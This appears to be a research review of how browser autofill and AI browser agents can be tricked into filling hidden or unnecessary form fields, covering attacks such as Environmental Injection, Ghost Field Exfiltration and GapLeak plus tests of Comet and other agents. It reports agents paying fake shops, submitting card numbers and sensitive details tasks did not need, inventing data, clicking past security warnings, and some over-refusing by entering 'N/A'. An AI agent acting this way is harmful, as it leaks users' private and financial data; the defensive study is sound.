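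Hidden fields are hard to detect partly because a browser can read each element's position, size and style, but what a person sees depends on how all the elements combine. A fully opaque box of the right size and in the right place can still be invisible if its colours match the background. Lin and colleagues mention such colour tricks as a likely gap in their detection method, and argue that purely technical defences will always be incomplete.

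Legitimate websites also have reasons to hide fields. Many ask for a username first and show the password box only on the next step. Bitwarden refused to fill hidden contact and card fields under fourteen of the fifteen hiding methods, so it could clearly check whether a field was visible. On login forms, however, it filled a hidden password field if it found no visible one. Its developers told Fu and Wang that two-step logins may need this. Shops whose address forms change with the customer's country have a similar reason to hide fields.

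A field may also be temporarily hidden behind a cookie notice or menu bar, or be further down the page than the user has scrolled. Some developers make the real input transparent and draw a more attractive one on top. A strict rule against filling hidden fields would stop autofill from working on these forms, and users would probably blame the browser.

Several makers of password managers also objected to the time a check would take. KeePassXC's developers said a thorough one could be very slow. 1Password replied that a compromised browser fell outside its security model and, according to Fu and Wang, that users are responsible once they choose to autofill. LastPass confirmed the problem but had not fixed it when the study appeared.

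Speed is a weaker objection to blocking hidden fields than the risk of breaking honest forms. Lin and colleagues wrote a Chrome extension that looks for hidden fields and either warns the user or removes them from the page. It took 13 milliseconds on average across 500 pages. In a manual check of 140 pages, the detection method found all 282 hidden fields and wrongly flagged only 6 of 546 visible ones. But the check didn't assess whether sites had a good reason to hide the fields. Removing a password box that is hidden until the second step of a login would break the login, even though the extension had detected the field correctly.

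Fu and Wang suggested giving a screenshot of the page to a vision model, which would judge the form by its appearance. This would avoid having to anticipate every styling trick, but the model they tried took about 18 seconds per request. The method also wouldn't help with two-step logins, because a screenshot can't distinguish a legitimate hidden field from a malicious one.

### Warnings, encryption and reauthentication

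Firefox and Safari told users what they were about to fill, which a browser can do even if it can't tell which hidden fields are legitimate. When Lin and colleagues examined Firefox's message, it had only five broad categories. If a form showed a country field and hid a street address field, the message would mention an address, and the user would see nothing odd. On 650 of the 5,295 sites with hidden fields in Firefox, the message was too coarse to reveal what data the site would get.

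Safari gave more detail, but only when the user clicked certain boxes. Users who clicked the name box first, which is usually at the top of a form, saw only the broad labels. The authors recommended specific labels everywhere, though they did not test whether users would read them. In 2024, Fu and Wang found that Safari still showed the label "address" when the only visible address field was the city.

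Browsers give saved cards extra protection. In 2020, they filled a card number only on pages loaded over HTTPS, the encrypted version of HTTP, and only if the form also asked for an expiry date or security code. Encryption protects the number only on its way to the site, and anyone building a page to collect card numbers can easily add an expiry field.

In the 2024 study, every manager that could fill a card form showed that card details were involved. This helps users on a newsletter page, where a card suggestion looks out of place. Only Dashlane required users to re-enter their master password before it filled a card. Chrome did not require reauthentication in those tests, although its current default settings do for sensitive information.

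Reauthentication adds a second pause and keeps a stranger at an unlocked computer from using the card. It confirms who is at the keyboard but doesn't check where the card number is going or whether the site needs it. Someone subscribing to a gardening newsletter might well stop if asked for a fingerprint, but the same request would seem normal at a fake shop, where the customer expects to pay.

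## AI agents begin to fill forms, 2024 and 2025

Fingerprint checks, warning labels and the rule that autofill requires a click all depend on a person being at the screen. When a browser agent fills in the form, the agent makes the click, so the click no longer shows that a person has looked at the page.

### When software supplies the click

When a person clicks an autofill suggestion, the browser releases the saved data. The click is also some evidence, though often weak, that the person has seen the form and wants to fill it. An agent's click also releases the data but provides no such evidence.

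A browser may be unable to tell an AI agent's clicks from a person's. Claude Computer Use, an Anthropic tool that operates a whole desktop, clicks through xdotool, a program that imitates a mouse and keyboard. The browser receives much the same signal as it would from a real mouse.

Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, ran several tests on eight agents. One test involved a browser rule meant to require a person's action. Under this rule, a page embedded from another company can ask for access to its stored cookies only after a user gesture, such as pressing a button. The researchers put a button marked "View Content" in an embedded page. Claude for Chrome, Comet and Amazon's Nova Act each pressed it, and the browser granted access automatically. The test involved cookies, not addresses or cards, but it shows that software can satisfy a rule of this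 kind.

Earlier research cited by Ukani and colleagues found that the vast majority of people heed browser warnings about dangerous sites. AI agents responded less consistently. Comet and Claude for Chrome refused to visit a page whose security certificate the browser didn't trust. Browser Use, an open-source agent that the researchers ran with a Claude Sonnet model, clicked through the warning to finish its task. Six of the eight agents showed no warning for a test page on Google's list of phishing sites.

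Having an agent fill in a form instead of a person doesn't necessarily increase every risk, because an agent that reads the page's code can find hidden fields that a person can't see. Whether it finds them depends on what its software passes to the language model.

### What an agent can see of a form

The three common kinds of observation reveal different fields. The table shows what each kind usually contains, although an agent's developers may trim an observation before the model receives it.

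| State of the field | DOM or HTML | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden with the display or visibility property | present | absent | absent |
| Transparent | present | present | absent, but may leave a gap |
| Covered by something else | present | present | absent |
| Moved off the screen | present | present | absent |
| Not hidden, but further down the page | present | present | absent until the agent scrolls |

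The accessibility tree leaves out fields hidden with the two standard properties because those properties hide an element from everyone, including people who use screen readers. It keeps text positioned off the screen, which screen readers can still read out.

HTML reveals the most fields, but it doesn't always show that they are hidden. The instruction that makes a field transparent is often in a separate style sheet. An agent that reads only the form's HTML may therefore find a field labelled "Card number" with no sign that people can't see it. To detect that it is hidden, the agent would have to compare the code with a screenshot or query the browser about how it displays the field.

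An agent that works only from screenshots can't see hidden boxes, so it can't deliberately type into them. But if it clicks an autofill suggestion in a visible box, the browser may fill the hidden boxes too, as it does for a person.

Many agents use both a page's HTML and screenshots of it. Guardio reported that Comet scanned a shop's HTML directly, and Guardio's March 2026 follow-up, *AgenticBlabbering*, found screenshots in the traffic Comet sent while working. An agent that has both may not compare them.

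### The Environmental Injection Attack

*EIA* (Liao, Mo and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attack, called an Environmental Injection Attack, that adds a field to a genuine website. The agent can find the field in the HTML, but the field doesn't appear in the screenshot or on the user's screen.

The attacker controls part of an otherwise legitimate page. This could happen because the site's developers used a code library that somebody had tampered with, or because one of the developers was dishonest. The attacker doesn't know what the user has asked the agent to do.

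The researchers attacked SeeAct, a research agent that chooses each action in two stages. First, the model looks at a screenshot and describes the next action in words, such as typing the user's email address into the email box. Then it uses the HTML to match that description to an element on the page.

The added field was fully transparent, and its wording presented it as the right place for the data. In one version it also copied the style and naming of the real field. The first stage worked normally because the screenshot showed nothing unusual, but the second stage could then choose the added field instead of the real one. A script sent whatever the agent typed there to the attacker and removed the field, and the agent continued its task.

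Liao and colleagues took 177 steps involving personal data from Mind2Web, a collection of human-written tasks on 137 real websites, and ran them on saved copies of the pages. An attack counted as successful if the agent chose the added field and typed the correct data into it. The researchers tried three ways of building the field in eight positions on the page, and the table gives the most successful combination for each model.

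| Model | Steps completed correctly without an attack | Highest attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 78% | 70% |
| LLaVA-1.6 (Qwen, 72 billion parameters) | 55% | 49% |
| LLaVA-1.6 (Mistral, 7 billion parameters) | 10% | 16% |

The 70% figure comes from a copied field placed just above the real one. A copied field at the bottom of the page succeeded against GPT-4V only 4% of the time, and the average across all eight positions was 38%. These results come from models that are now old, tested in one agent framework, so they don't estimate how current products would behave.

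The researchers concluded that more capable models were also more vulnerable. The way attacks were scored may explain part of this pattern. An attack counts as successful only if the model types the right value into a box, so a model that fails at nine out of ten ordinary steps will often fail to leak the data correctly too.

A second version of the attack tried to obtain the user's whole request, which for a flight booking could include the dates and route as well as an email address. It never worked with a fully transparent field, because SeeAct's first stage used only the screenshot and kept planning to type the email address alone. When the researchers made the field faintly visible, at 20% opacity, GPT-4V typed the full request into it in up to 16% of steps, while the other two models never did.

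The lower figure is arguably more important. On a page that an attacker controls, an ordinary script can already read what anyone types into the real fields, as Liao and colleagues acknowledge, so a transparent box that collects an email address gives the attacker little new information. But an ordinary script can't obtain the full request unless the agent types it into the page.

The usual defences did little against either version. The malware scanner VirusTotal flagged none of the altered pages, because the added wording looked like normal guidance. Three warnings in the agent's instructions barely changed the attacks' success rates. Filtering out every transparent element would also remove those that legitimate sites later fade into view. Browser makers have much the same problem with hidden fields.

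These experiments did not use saved data. The user's request contained the personal details, and the agent generally had to enter them somewhere on the page to complete the task. The attack sent this necessary data to the wrong recipient, whereas the gardening newsletter's form includes a field for a card number that the task doesn't need.

### A fake shop and a saved card

In Guardio's test, Comet sometimes paid a fake Walmart shop with a saved card. This is the most direct evidence from this period that an agent can give a site a card saved in the browser. Guardio built the shop with a single prompt to Lovable, an AI website builder, and said setup took ten seconds. The request to Comet was only "Buy me an Apple Watch." Guardio classed the shop as an old scam aimed at people and tested prompt injection separately, so the result didn't depend on hidden commands.

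According to Guardio, the site contained many clues that it wasn't Walmart, but checking them was not part of Comet's task. Google Safe Browsing, the service behind many browsers' phishing warnings, was active in Comet but didn't block the shop.

Comet paid in only some of Guardio's runs, and Guardio published no counts. iTnews' *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say* reports that when the news site tried shopping online with Comet, the agent filled a basket but would not check out with payment details and personal information. This is consistent with Guardio's mixed results and suggests that not every user would have seen Comet make an unsupervised purchase.

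Guardio sells protection against online scams, so it benefits from alarming results. But it also reported the refusals, which makes its account more credible.

Comet's mistake in the test was to trust the shop. It didn't supply more data than it needed to, because a purchase requires a card and a delivery address. The test therefore doesn't show whether Comet would have entered the same card on a newsletter subscription form.

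Guardio argued that once an agent takes over, the person never gets a chance to notice the warning signs. This is only partly true of the shop test, in which a person reaches the shop through a misleading advert, spam email or search result before asking Comet to buy something there. The person has had a chance to see the page, though not the checkout.

The argument fits Guardio's second test better. The company sent an email from a new ProtonMail address, posing as an investment manager at the bank Wells Fargo. Comet marked the email as a task from the bank and followed its link to a real phishing page. According to Guardio, Comet then prompted the user to enter their login details and helped with the form, though iTnews described it as filling in the credentials automatically. The difference matters because a saved Wells Fargo password, unlike a saved card, should not have been available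 on the phishing page.

### Comet after the test

Windows Central's *A perfect trust chain gone rogue* and Tom's Hardware's *Perplexity's AI-powered Comet browser leaves users vulnerable to phishing scams* covered Guardio's findings in August 2025, and neither included a reply from Perplexity.

Both articles also covered a separate flaw. Brave, which makes a rival browser, reported in *Agentic Browser Security* that Comet passed part of a web page to its language model without separating that text from the user's instructions, so a page could contain commands that Comet would carry out. Fixing this flaw would not necessarily have stopped Comet from buying a watch at Guardio's shop, but the two findings soon became part of the same argument about whether Comet was safe. In a letter to Perplexity that October, Amazon (2025) cited the Tom's Hardware article among reports that Comet was vulnerable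 to prompt injection, phishing and scams.

The same is true of BrowseSafe, a later Perplexity defence. The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* (2025) links it to attackers who hide malicious instructions in websites, but Guardio's shop didn't depend on hidden instructions.

Another Perplexity update is more relevant to the shop test. Comet now pauses to ask the user's permission before it logs in to an account or makes a purchase, according to The Hans India's *Perplexity’s Comet Assistant Gets Major Upgrade With More Transparency, Control and Safety*. ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant* adds that users can choose to browse for themselves, let Comet act once, or let it act automatically. LatestLY's *Perplexity Comet Update* quotes a post announcing the changes, in which chief executive Aravind Srinivas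 mentioned asking permission to delegate a task to Comet. None of the three articles describes the update as a response to Guardio.

A pause before every purchase would have interrupted the runs in which Comet paid without asking. It might not cover the newsletter form, because signing up is neither a login nor a purchase. Comet also asks before it starts clicking links or filling in forms, but TechRadar's *Perplexity upgrades Comet to multitask across your tabs* reports that the user's choice lasts for the rest of the task. Someone who agrees at the start might not be asked again when the agent reaches the card number box.

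Digital Watch's *Comet browser update puts privacy in users’ hands* describes new settings in Perplexity's Comet that show what the browser stores locally and what it shares for processing. It also reports that passwords and payment details stay on the user's device. Local storage protects a card from a breach of Perplexity's servers, but it doesn't affect whether Comet types the card into a shop's form.

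There is little evidence about Comet's more recent behaviour. ecommerceguide's *Comet*, an entry in a directory of shopping tools, lists purchases "with confirmation at checkout". This matches Perplexity's announcement but isn't a test of it. In *AgenticBlabbering*, Guardio used Comet's own reactions to automatically improve a phishing page until it no longer triggered the agent's safeguards, which took under four minutes. Comet could therefore still be deceived in 2026, at least by a scam designed specifically for it, but this experiment did not repeat the saved-card test.

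### Eight agents and a shoe shop

The study by Ukani and colleagues, published in December 2025, is closer to the newsletter example because its task didn't require personal data. They told each agent to find the cheapest shoes on a test site, which linked to two product pages on other domains. One page asked for personal details, and the other was a normal page that served as a control.

The second page came in two versions. One showed the price but offered a discount to visitors who filled in a form. The other withheld the price until the visitor filled in the form, so an agent that refused could not complete its task. Agents could not find that price in the page's code because the researchers kept it on a server.

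The researchers invented a user called Sarah, with an email address, a postal code in Madison, Wisconsin, and a username and password. How they supplied these details depended on what each product supported. Some agents received them as personal preferences, through a connected Gmail account, or in an earlier chat. For three agents, the researchers saved an address and a password in the browser's autofill. If an agent disclosed something in these first tests, they then tested it with requests for Sarah's age, gender, sexual orientation, race and card number.

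| Agent | Details saved in the browser | Details given in an earlier chat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Computer Use | not disclosed | email, postal code, login, age, gender, sexual orientation, race |
| Claude for Chrome | not disclosed | postal code and age, only when the page withheld the price |
| Comet | not disclosed | not disclosed |
| Director | not tested | email, postal code, login, age, gender, sexual orientation, race, card number |
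| ChatGPT Agent | not tested | not disclosed |
| Project Mariner | not tested | not disclosed |
| Nova Act | not tested | not tested |
| Browser Use | not tested | not tested |

Director, a cloud-based agent from Browserbase, was the only agent to submit the card number. Claude Computer Use's output included a stated intention to enter the number, but what the researchers call a "critical override alert" stopped it. They don't explain where the alert came from. It could have been a safeguard outside the model, in which case the result is better evidence of how that safeguard works than of the model's judgement.

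Claude Computer Use didn't always disclose data. It asked the user first when the page offered a discount in return for an email address and when the page demanded a login before showing the price. In one test, ChatGPT Agent used its IP address to work out a postal code and sent the postal code to the page, without needing to get it from Sarah.

The three agents took the card number and other details they disclosed from the chat and typed them in. They did not use the browser's autofill, though the paper's abstract could suggest this by referring to agents "autocompleting" sensitive information. Some users might expect an agent to use what they have told it, but Sarah had asked only for a shoe price, which does not seem to require her race or her password.

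By contrast, all three agents with access to a saved address typed a made-up postal code into the page that withheld the price, instead of using the real one. They may not have noticed the saved address. Browsers usually offer saved data only when someone selects a field, and they draw the list of suggestions outside the page, so the list isn't in the page's HTML.

Guardio and Ukani and colleagues got opposite results with saved data in Comet. Several differences between the tests could explain this. Guardio asked for a purchase, which needs a card and an address, while Ukani and colleagues asked for a price and saved no card in autofill. Comet may also have changed between the two tests. The results are compatible with an agent that uses autofill at a checkout but not on a page that asks for a postal code. Neither group tested a saved card on a form that didn't need one.

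Browserbase dismissed the researchers' report about Director within a day. Anthropic asked for more information about both of its agents, which the researchers provided. The study reported no personal data leak involving Perplexity, but the company fixed Comet's missing phishing warnings by early December.

### Made-up card details

An agent can fill in a form without disclosing anything about the user. In the shoe study's control tests, the agents had none of Sarah's details. When the page required a postal code to show the price, six of the eight agents made one up. For email addresses, agents sometimes used placeholders such as "test@example.com". The researchers had given Sarah unusual details so that they could tell her real data from a model's guess.

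hCaptcha's *Browser Agent Safety is an Afterthought for Vendors* (2025) is easy to misread for this reason. It lists "credit card auto-fill" as a problem with ChatGPT Atlas, Gemini Computer Use and Comet. The testers' notes describe agents entering dummy expiry dates and security codes that nobody had given them. That is invention by the language model, not autofill in the browser's sense, and the report gives no example of a saved card being released.

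hCaptcha was also studying a different threat. Its testers gave five agents 20 kinds of abusive task, such as trying out lists of card numbers or resetting someone else's password. The person giving the instructions was the wrongdoer, and the possible victims were websites and other people. hCaptcha sells tools that detect bots and agents, so it has a commercial interest in presenting them as dangerous to websites.

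The invented security codes show that some agents will fill a payment box even when they don have the real data. On the gardening newsletter's form, a made-up card number would cost the user nothing directly, but a real one would let the operator try to charge the card. An experiment that recorded only whether the agent filled the box would not distinguish the two cases.

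## Forms that obtain extra data without hidden instructions, 2026

Several later experiments, most of them from 2026, more closely resemble the gardening newsletter example. In them, the agent has the user's details or can find them, the form has more fields than the task needs, and nothing on the page is presented as a command.

### Why a model fills a box the task doesn't need

A user who tells an agent to "fill in this form" probably means the boxes they can see and would expect to complete, but the words cover every box on the page. Dos Santos, Terada and colleagues argue in *AI, Fill This Form*, a paper for the Brazilian cybersecurity symposium SBSeg 2026, that this breadth is the main reason their attack works. This is their interpretation, as they didn't test it by comparing broad requests with narrow ones.

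An agent can also mistake an empty optional field for unfinished work. In *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested this most directly. They built ten mock phone apps that record every edit to a form, including text the agent later deletes. In one test, they put an optional personal field between two required ones, such as date of birth between phone number and gender. The agent already had the date of birth and was free to use it, but the task didn't call for it.

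All five models did worse on this test than on the other two, which checked whether agents requested permissions they didn't need and whether they retyped a phone number into a promotional box. In the mock government app, the average score for leaving optional fields alone was 41 out of 100. Tang and colleagues attribute the failures to a bias towards completing things, because the optional field involved no permission to misjudge and no trick to spot. They point out that most tests of phone agents reward finishing the task and don't record what the agent typed.

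Language models tend to go along with suggestions, and Cheong and colleagues argue that an agent can therefore mistake a form's helper text for a requirement. On one of their travel forms, the text beside an optional payment box read "an invoice or card note can help", which a person would probably take as permission to skip the box.

Such wording is close to prompt injection, since the operator writes it to influence whoever fills in the form. But it stays within the user's task and contains no commands, and honest websites use similar helper text. A filter that blocked it would also block a lot of ordinary guidance.

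### Visible boxes that don't belong

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, added visible, inappropriate form fields to copies of real web pages. For example, they added a field for a credit score to an airline page that needed only a surname and confirmation code to find a booking. They used 39 tasks on 19 websites, including those of airlines, car rental firms and health services.

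Five of the six agents were language models running in Browser Use, and the sixth was OpenAI's Operator. All six worked from screenshots. Each agent's prompt contained the user's details, including an income, a credit score and a health insurance number, and told the agent that it was "privacy-conscious". The researchers gave 39 people the same pages and an invented identity to use.

| | Entered the inappropriate data | Completed the task |
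|---|---|---|
| Operator | 8% | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% | 97% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26% | 92% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77% | 90% |
| Human participants | 74% | 100% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that agents trade off privacy against usefulness, which fits Operator's results better than the others. Operator stopped or asked the user whenever sensitive information came up, even if the task needed it, and so finished only a third of the tasks. GPT-4o and Gemini completed more tasks than Claude and entered the inappropriate data about a third as often, so an agent could finish these forms without filling every box.

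Three quarters of the human participants entered the data despite instructions to avoid privacy violations, which is evidence against Cheong and colleagues' assumption that people would leave such boxes empty. However, the credit score belonged to a fictional person, and people may take more care with their own. The models in this study are now old, so its percentages are mainly of historical interest.

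### Ghost Field Exfiltration

Dos Santos and colleagues combined unnecessary fields with the hiding techniques that earlier researchers had used against browser autofill. They call the attack Ghost Field Exfiltration. The attacker runs the whole website, whereas in the Environmental Injection Attack the attacker adds a field to someone else's page. A visitor sees an email field and a submit button, but the page's DOM also contains fields for other data, hidden by styling that, for example, makes them almost transparent or shrinks them to nothing.

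The researchers used AI to generate 100 such pages. The pages covered five kinds of website, from news to government portals, and five types of data, with four pages for each combination. The researchers opened every page in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, once with each of three models, for a total of 300 trials. In each trial, the user supplied personal details and told the agent to fill in the page at a given link.

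The agent submitted all the data the page was designed to collect in 64% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, 27% with Sonnet 4.6 and 19% with Opus 4.6. An agent that filled in any of the hidden fields usually filled in all of them, so partial disclosures were rare.

| Type of data | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal identification | 95% | 45% | 25% |
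| Professional details | 95% | 45% | 30% |
| Location | 80% | 45% | 40% |
| Infrastructure secrets, such as API keys | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Cryptocurrency keys and similar | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| All types | 64% | 27% | 19% |

Each percentage for a single type of data comes from 20 trials, so the gap between 25% and 40% for Opus is three trials. The gap between personal details and secret keys is much too large to be due to chance.

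Dos Santos and colleagues infer that the models recognise certain kinds of data as sensitive but don't detect that the form is abusive. Opus left hidden key boxes empty more reliably than hidden address boxes, which suggests that it wasn't detecting hidden fields. The result would also fit a model that has learned that many legitimate forms include a field for an address but none include one for a private key.

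It is hard to say where a payment card would fall under either explanation, and no trial included one. A card number is a secret with a recognisable format, like a key, but honest forms routinely ask for it. The nearest evidence comes from *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which had 12 agents do office tasks, writing messages and documents from sources that also contained private information. On average, the agents leaked card information in 17.1% of cases, compared with 29.4% for US social security numbers, 76.5% for booking details and 84.7% for personal preferences. Models seem to disclose card numbers less often than most data. But they have no reason to include a card number in an update to a colleague, and a form field labelled "Card number" seems to give them one.

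Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to everyday use. The researchers ran the extension in a mode called "act without question", so no approval prompts interrupted the agent. The agent also filled in the form with data from a PDF open in the browser, a web address in the prompt, or text the user had pasted into the chat, never with data from autofill.

The source of the data made a large difference to how much the stronger models leaked. Opus gave up all the details in 39% of trials when the user had pasted them into the chat, and in under 12% when it had to get them from the PDF or the web address. Sonnet's results pointed the same way, while Haiku leaked at a high rate whatever the source. Dos Santos and colleagues suggest that a model treats pasted details as approved for use on the form. If so, a card saved in the browser might get more protection than one the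 user has mentioned in the chat, but nobody has tested that.

The study did not test a version of the pages with the extra fields visible, so it can't show whether hiding a field changes how likely an agent is to fill it. Hiding a field mainly keeps the user from noticing it before handing the task to the agent.

### GapLeak and the missing answer

Cheong and colleagues used only visible fields. The attacker in GapLeak is a website operator who chooses the form's fields, helper text and error messages. The user wants to use the site and gives the agent a short summary of the information the task should need. But the form has a required field whose answer isn't in the summary.

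In the product return described earlier, the missing answer might be the order number. An agent that searches the user's shop account for it may first open the order history, the address book and the billing page, and their contents stay in its context. The form then offers optional boxes for details the agent now has, such as a backup contact or earlier conversations with customer support, with a note that these could save time later.

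In this study, the leak is the information that the agent picked up along the way and entered in the optional fields. The order number doesn't count, because the form can't be submitted without it.

The researchers built four scenarios: a job application, a product return, a travel booking and a medical intake form. They ran them with six main models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in three agent frameworks. Of the frameworks, Browser Use launches its own browser, DoBrowser is a commercial Chrome extension, and Agent-E adds an overlay to the page. The researchers ran each combination ten times.

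Their headline figure of about 37% is easy to misread as the share of runs that leaked. It is the midpoint of two scores, both of which measure how much an agent disclosed in the runs where it completed the task:

- The over-disclosure score covers the user's own information. In each scenario the researchers sorted the sensitive material into five categories and gave each a weight from 1 to 5. The score is the average of two percentages: the share of categories that the agent disclosed, and the same share with the weights applied. An agent that added only billing details to the return form would have disclosed one category of five (20%) and 5 of the 16 points of weight (31%), for a score of about 26%. The average was 36.2%.
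- The third-party score is the share of listed details about other people, such as relatives and referees, that the agent disclosed. The average was 38.6%.

A third measure, policy-compliant success, counts the runs in which the agent completed the task and disclosed nothing beyond what the form required.

Scores differed widely between frameworks. DoBrowser's over-disclosure scores were between 66% and 79% in every scenario except the job application. Cheong and colleagues attribute this to its design, which reads the page and acts in a single step, without a planning stage where the agent might question a field. Agent-E scored 11% or less in three scenarios, but it completed only 10% to 20% of its tasks, and the scores exclude failed runs. When all runs are counted, it disclosed something it shouldn't have in 16% to 32% of them, depending on the scenario.

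### Guidance, gaps and guesses

To separate the effect of the guidance from that of the missing answer, Cheong and colleagues first gave the agents full access to the user's materials and compared an ordinary return form with a manipulated one. Sonnet 4.6's over-disclosure score rose from 2.6% on the ordinary form to 91.9% on the manipulated one. GPT 5.4's score rose from zero to 85.8% and Haiku 4.5's from zero to 24%, while the other three models disclosed nothing on either form. The manipulated version also split the form into several steps, so the wording may not account for the whole increase.

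Cheong and colleagues then kept the manipulated form and varied the summary. When the summary contained every required answer, Haiku's over-disclosure score was zero on the return form and 44.5% on the medical form. When one answer was missing, the scores rose to 58.1% and 81.3%. They call the missing answer the primary driver of disclosure, which fits the results in these two scenarios well.

In the travel booking, by contrast, several models disclosed more when the summary was complete. With no missing answer to deal with, they followed the page's suggestions and added payment information and other people's contact details. When an answer was missing, they concentrated on the required boxes and left the optional ones blank. A complete summary is therefore not a dependable defence, and the operator can always add another required box.

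In the job application, the missing answer was an email address, and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro made one up in every run. None of them disclosed anything private, but the employer couldn't reach the candidate at the made-up address. Cheong and colleagues suggest that agents guess when an answer has a predictable format, like an email address, and search when it doesn't, like an order number or an insurance ID. The made-up postal codes in the earlier shoe-shop experiment fit this pattern. An agent could either guess or search for a card number, which has a fixed length and a known structure.

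Developers can also train an agent to ask the user for missing details. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of Microsoft browser agents whose training examples show the agent requesting any required information the user hasn't supplied. An automatic check excluded examples in which the agent had made up personal information. If a newsletter form required card details, an agent that had learned this rule would ask the user, who could then question why a newsletter needs a card.

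But the rule covers only missing answers, not unnecessary fields. In the training examples, when the user has supplied all the details, the agent fills them in on every page, so it would probably fill in an optional address field too.

### Telling agents to hold back

The simplest defence is to give the agent an instruction, and Cheong and colleagues tried two. In the mild one, they advised the agent that the summary should normally be enough and discouraged it from opening other sources. In the strict one, they listed the sources it could use and the fields it could submit. In both, they told the agent to leave a box blank if the permitted sources didn't have the answer.

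The table gives the averages across all models, frameworks and scenarios. The last column is the third divided by the second.

| Condition | Completed the task | Completed it with no excess disclosure | Clean share of completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary form, full materials | 62.0% | 29.7% | 48% |
| Manipulated form, complete summary | 59.1% | 31.1% | 53% |
| Manipulated form, one answer missing | 41.1% | 10.3% | 25% |
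| The same, with the mild instruction | 38.3% | 20.8% | 54% |
| The same, with the strict instruction | 29.8% | 23.3% | 78% |

Cheong and colleagues present this as a trade-off in which agents protect privacy by finishing fewer tasks. It is unclear how much the instructions reduce completion, because the paper gives two completion rates for the missing-answer condition, 41.1% and 52.8%. Depending on which rate is correct, the mild instruction lowered completion by 3 or 14 percentage points.

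The instructions also worked better than the paper's introduction suggests. The introduction puts disclosure under the strict version at 77% of completed tasks, but the paper's averages imply about 22%. The 77% matches the share of all runs that either failed or disclosed extra data. The strict instruction more than doubled the share of runs that completed the task without disclosing extra data, from 10.3% to 23.3%.

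Some of the lost completions also result from the scoring, which counts a task as failed if the agent obeys the instruction and leaves a required box blank. The user may be better off with an unfinished return form than with a finished one that contains their billing records. On the travel form, however, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4 became overly cautious, entering "N/A" in required boxes and never completing a booking.

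The instructions worked best where the sensitive boxes were clearly separate from the required ones. On the medical form, the strict version stopped all disclosure in Browser Use. The agents still opened the sensitive records but did not submit them, which is one reason Cheong and colleagues prefer an automatic check at submission.

Other researchers have had very different results with instructions, and much seems to depend on how specific the instructions are. In *AgentPrivArena*, Wang and Zhang (2026) asked five models in general terms to be careful with privacy before tasks such as sending emails and posting messages. The average leak rate fell only from 46.8% to 43.0%. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study had a similarly general prompt.

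Goel and Gurevych (2026) tested more specific instructions in *Capable but Careless*. One made the agent name the recipient of a message, and the kind of information suitable for that recipient, before writing it. Across three models, leaks fell from 51.7% to 16.2% of the runs in which the agent attempted the task. The agents also included the necessary information more often, in 86.3% of cases instead of 63.2%. Leaking less didn't make the messages less complete, probably because the agents already had everything they needed to include. In GapLeak, a required answer was missing, so an agent that held back information couldn't finish.

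Withholding data may be more reliable than asking the agent to ignore it. *SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents shopping on Amazon and eBay with prompts that mixed useful details with irrelevant ones, such as a divorce. The agents revealed irrelevant details through their searches and clicks, and telling them not to sometimes made this worse. Removing those details beforehand raised task success by up to 17.9%. This is practical when the user types the details into a prompt, but much less so when they are stored in an account the user is logged in to.

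### Stronger and newer models

The evidence is mixed on whether better models will largely solve the problem. Ghost Field Exfiltration suggests they will, since Opus 4.6 disclosed everything less than a third as often as Haiku 4.5. GapLeak suggests otherwise, since Sonnet 4.6 disclosed far more than Haiku 4.5 on the manipulated return form. GPT 5.4 also disclosed far more than GPT 5.4 Mini on that form, although Mini completed the task only once in ten runs.

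A stronger model could be less vulnerable to Ghost Field Exfiltration but more vulnerable to GapLeak. In Ghost Field Exfiltration, the user has already handed over the data or pointed to it, and a stronger model is more likely to notice that something is wrong with the page. In GapLeak, the agent has to navigate an account to find the data, which stronger models do better, and the form looks legitimate.

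Tang and colleagues found a similar pattern on phones. Claude Opus 4.6 completed the most tasks, 82.8%, but ranked fourth of five on privacy. They explain that it got further into the apps and so reached more forms that it could overfill. Kimi K2.5 had the best privacy score and completed 65.2% of tasks.

An agent's developer seems to affect how often it leaks private information more than its general ability does. In Goel and Gurevych's tests of 15 agents, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both completed most of their tasks, but Opus leaked in 14.0% of the runs it attempted and Gemini in 98.3%. Opus leaked more often when it had to operate the apps through their screens instead of receiving their contents as text, doing so in 6 of the 14 runs in which it produced a message or other result. Goel and Gurevych selected scenarios in which other models had already failed, so the ranking is more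 informative than the percentages.

Guo and colleagues' October 2026 study tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The lowest leak rate was 32.5%, for Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, and the highest was 94.4%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent framework. These tasks too were unusually hard, because the researchers worded them to tempt agents into including too much, for example by asking for a briefing that could stand on its own. The rates therefore can't be compared with Goel and Gurevych's or used to conclude that Opus 5 is worse than Opus 4.7.

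Neither study used web forms, and the form experiments used older models, so it is still unknown how these newer models would treat the newsletter's card box. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that a single test would understate the risk, because an agent that leaves the card box empty once may still fill it on another visit. When they ran each task five times, the share of tasks with at least one leak rose by 4 to 19 percentage points.

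## Letting the browser fill the form so that the model never sees the data

In most of these experiments, the language model had the user's details in its context or could find them, and the agent typed them into the form. With browser-mediated filling, the agent instead asks the browser to enter the saved values, so a card number can go into the form without the model ever receiving it.

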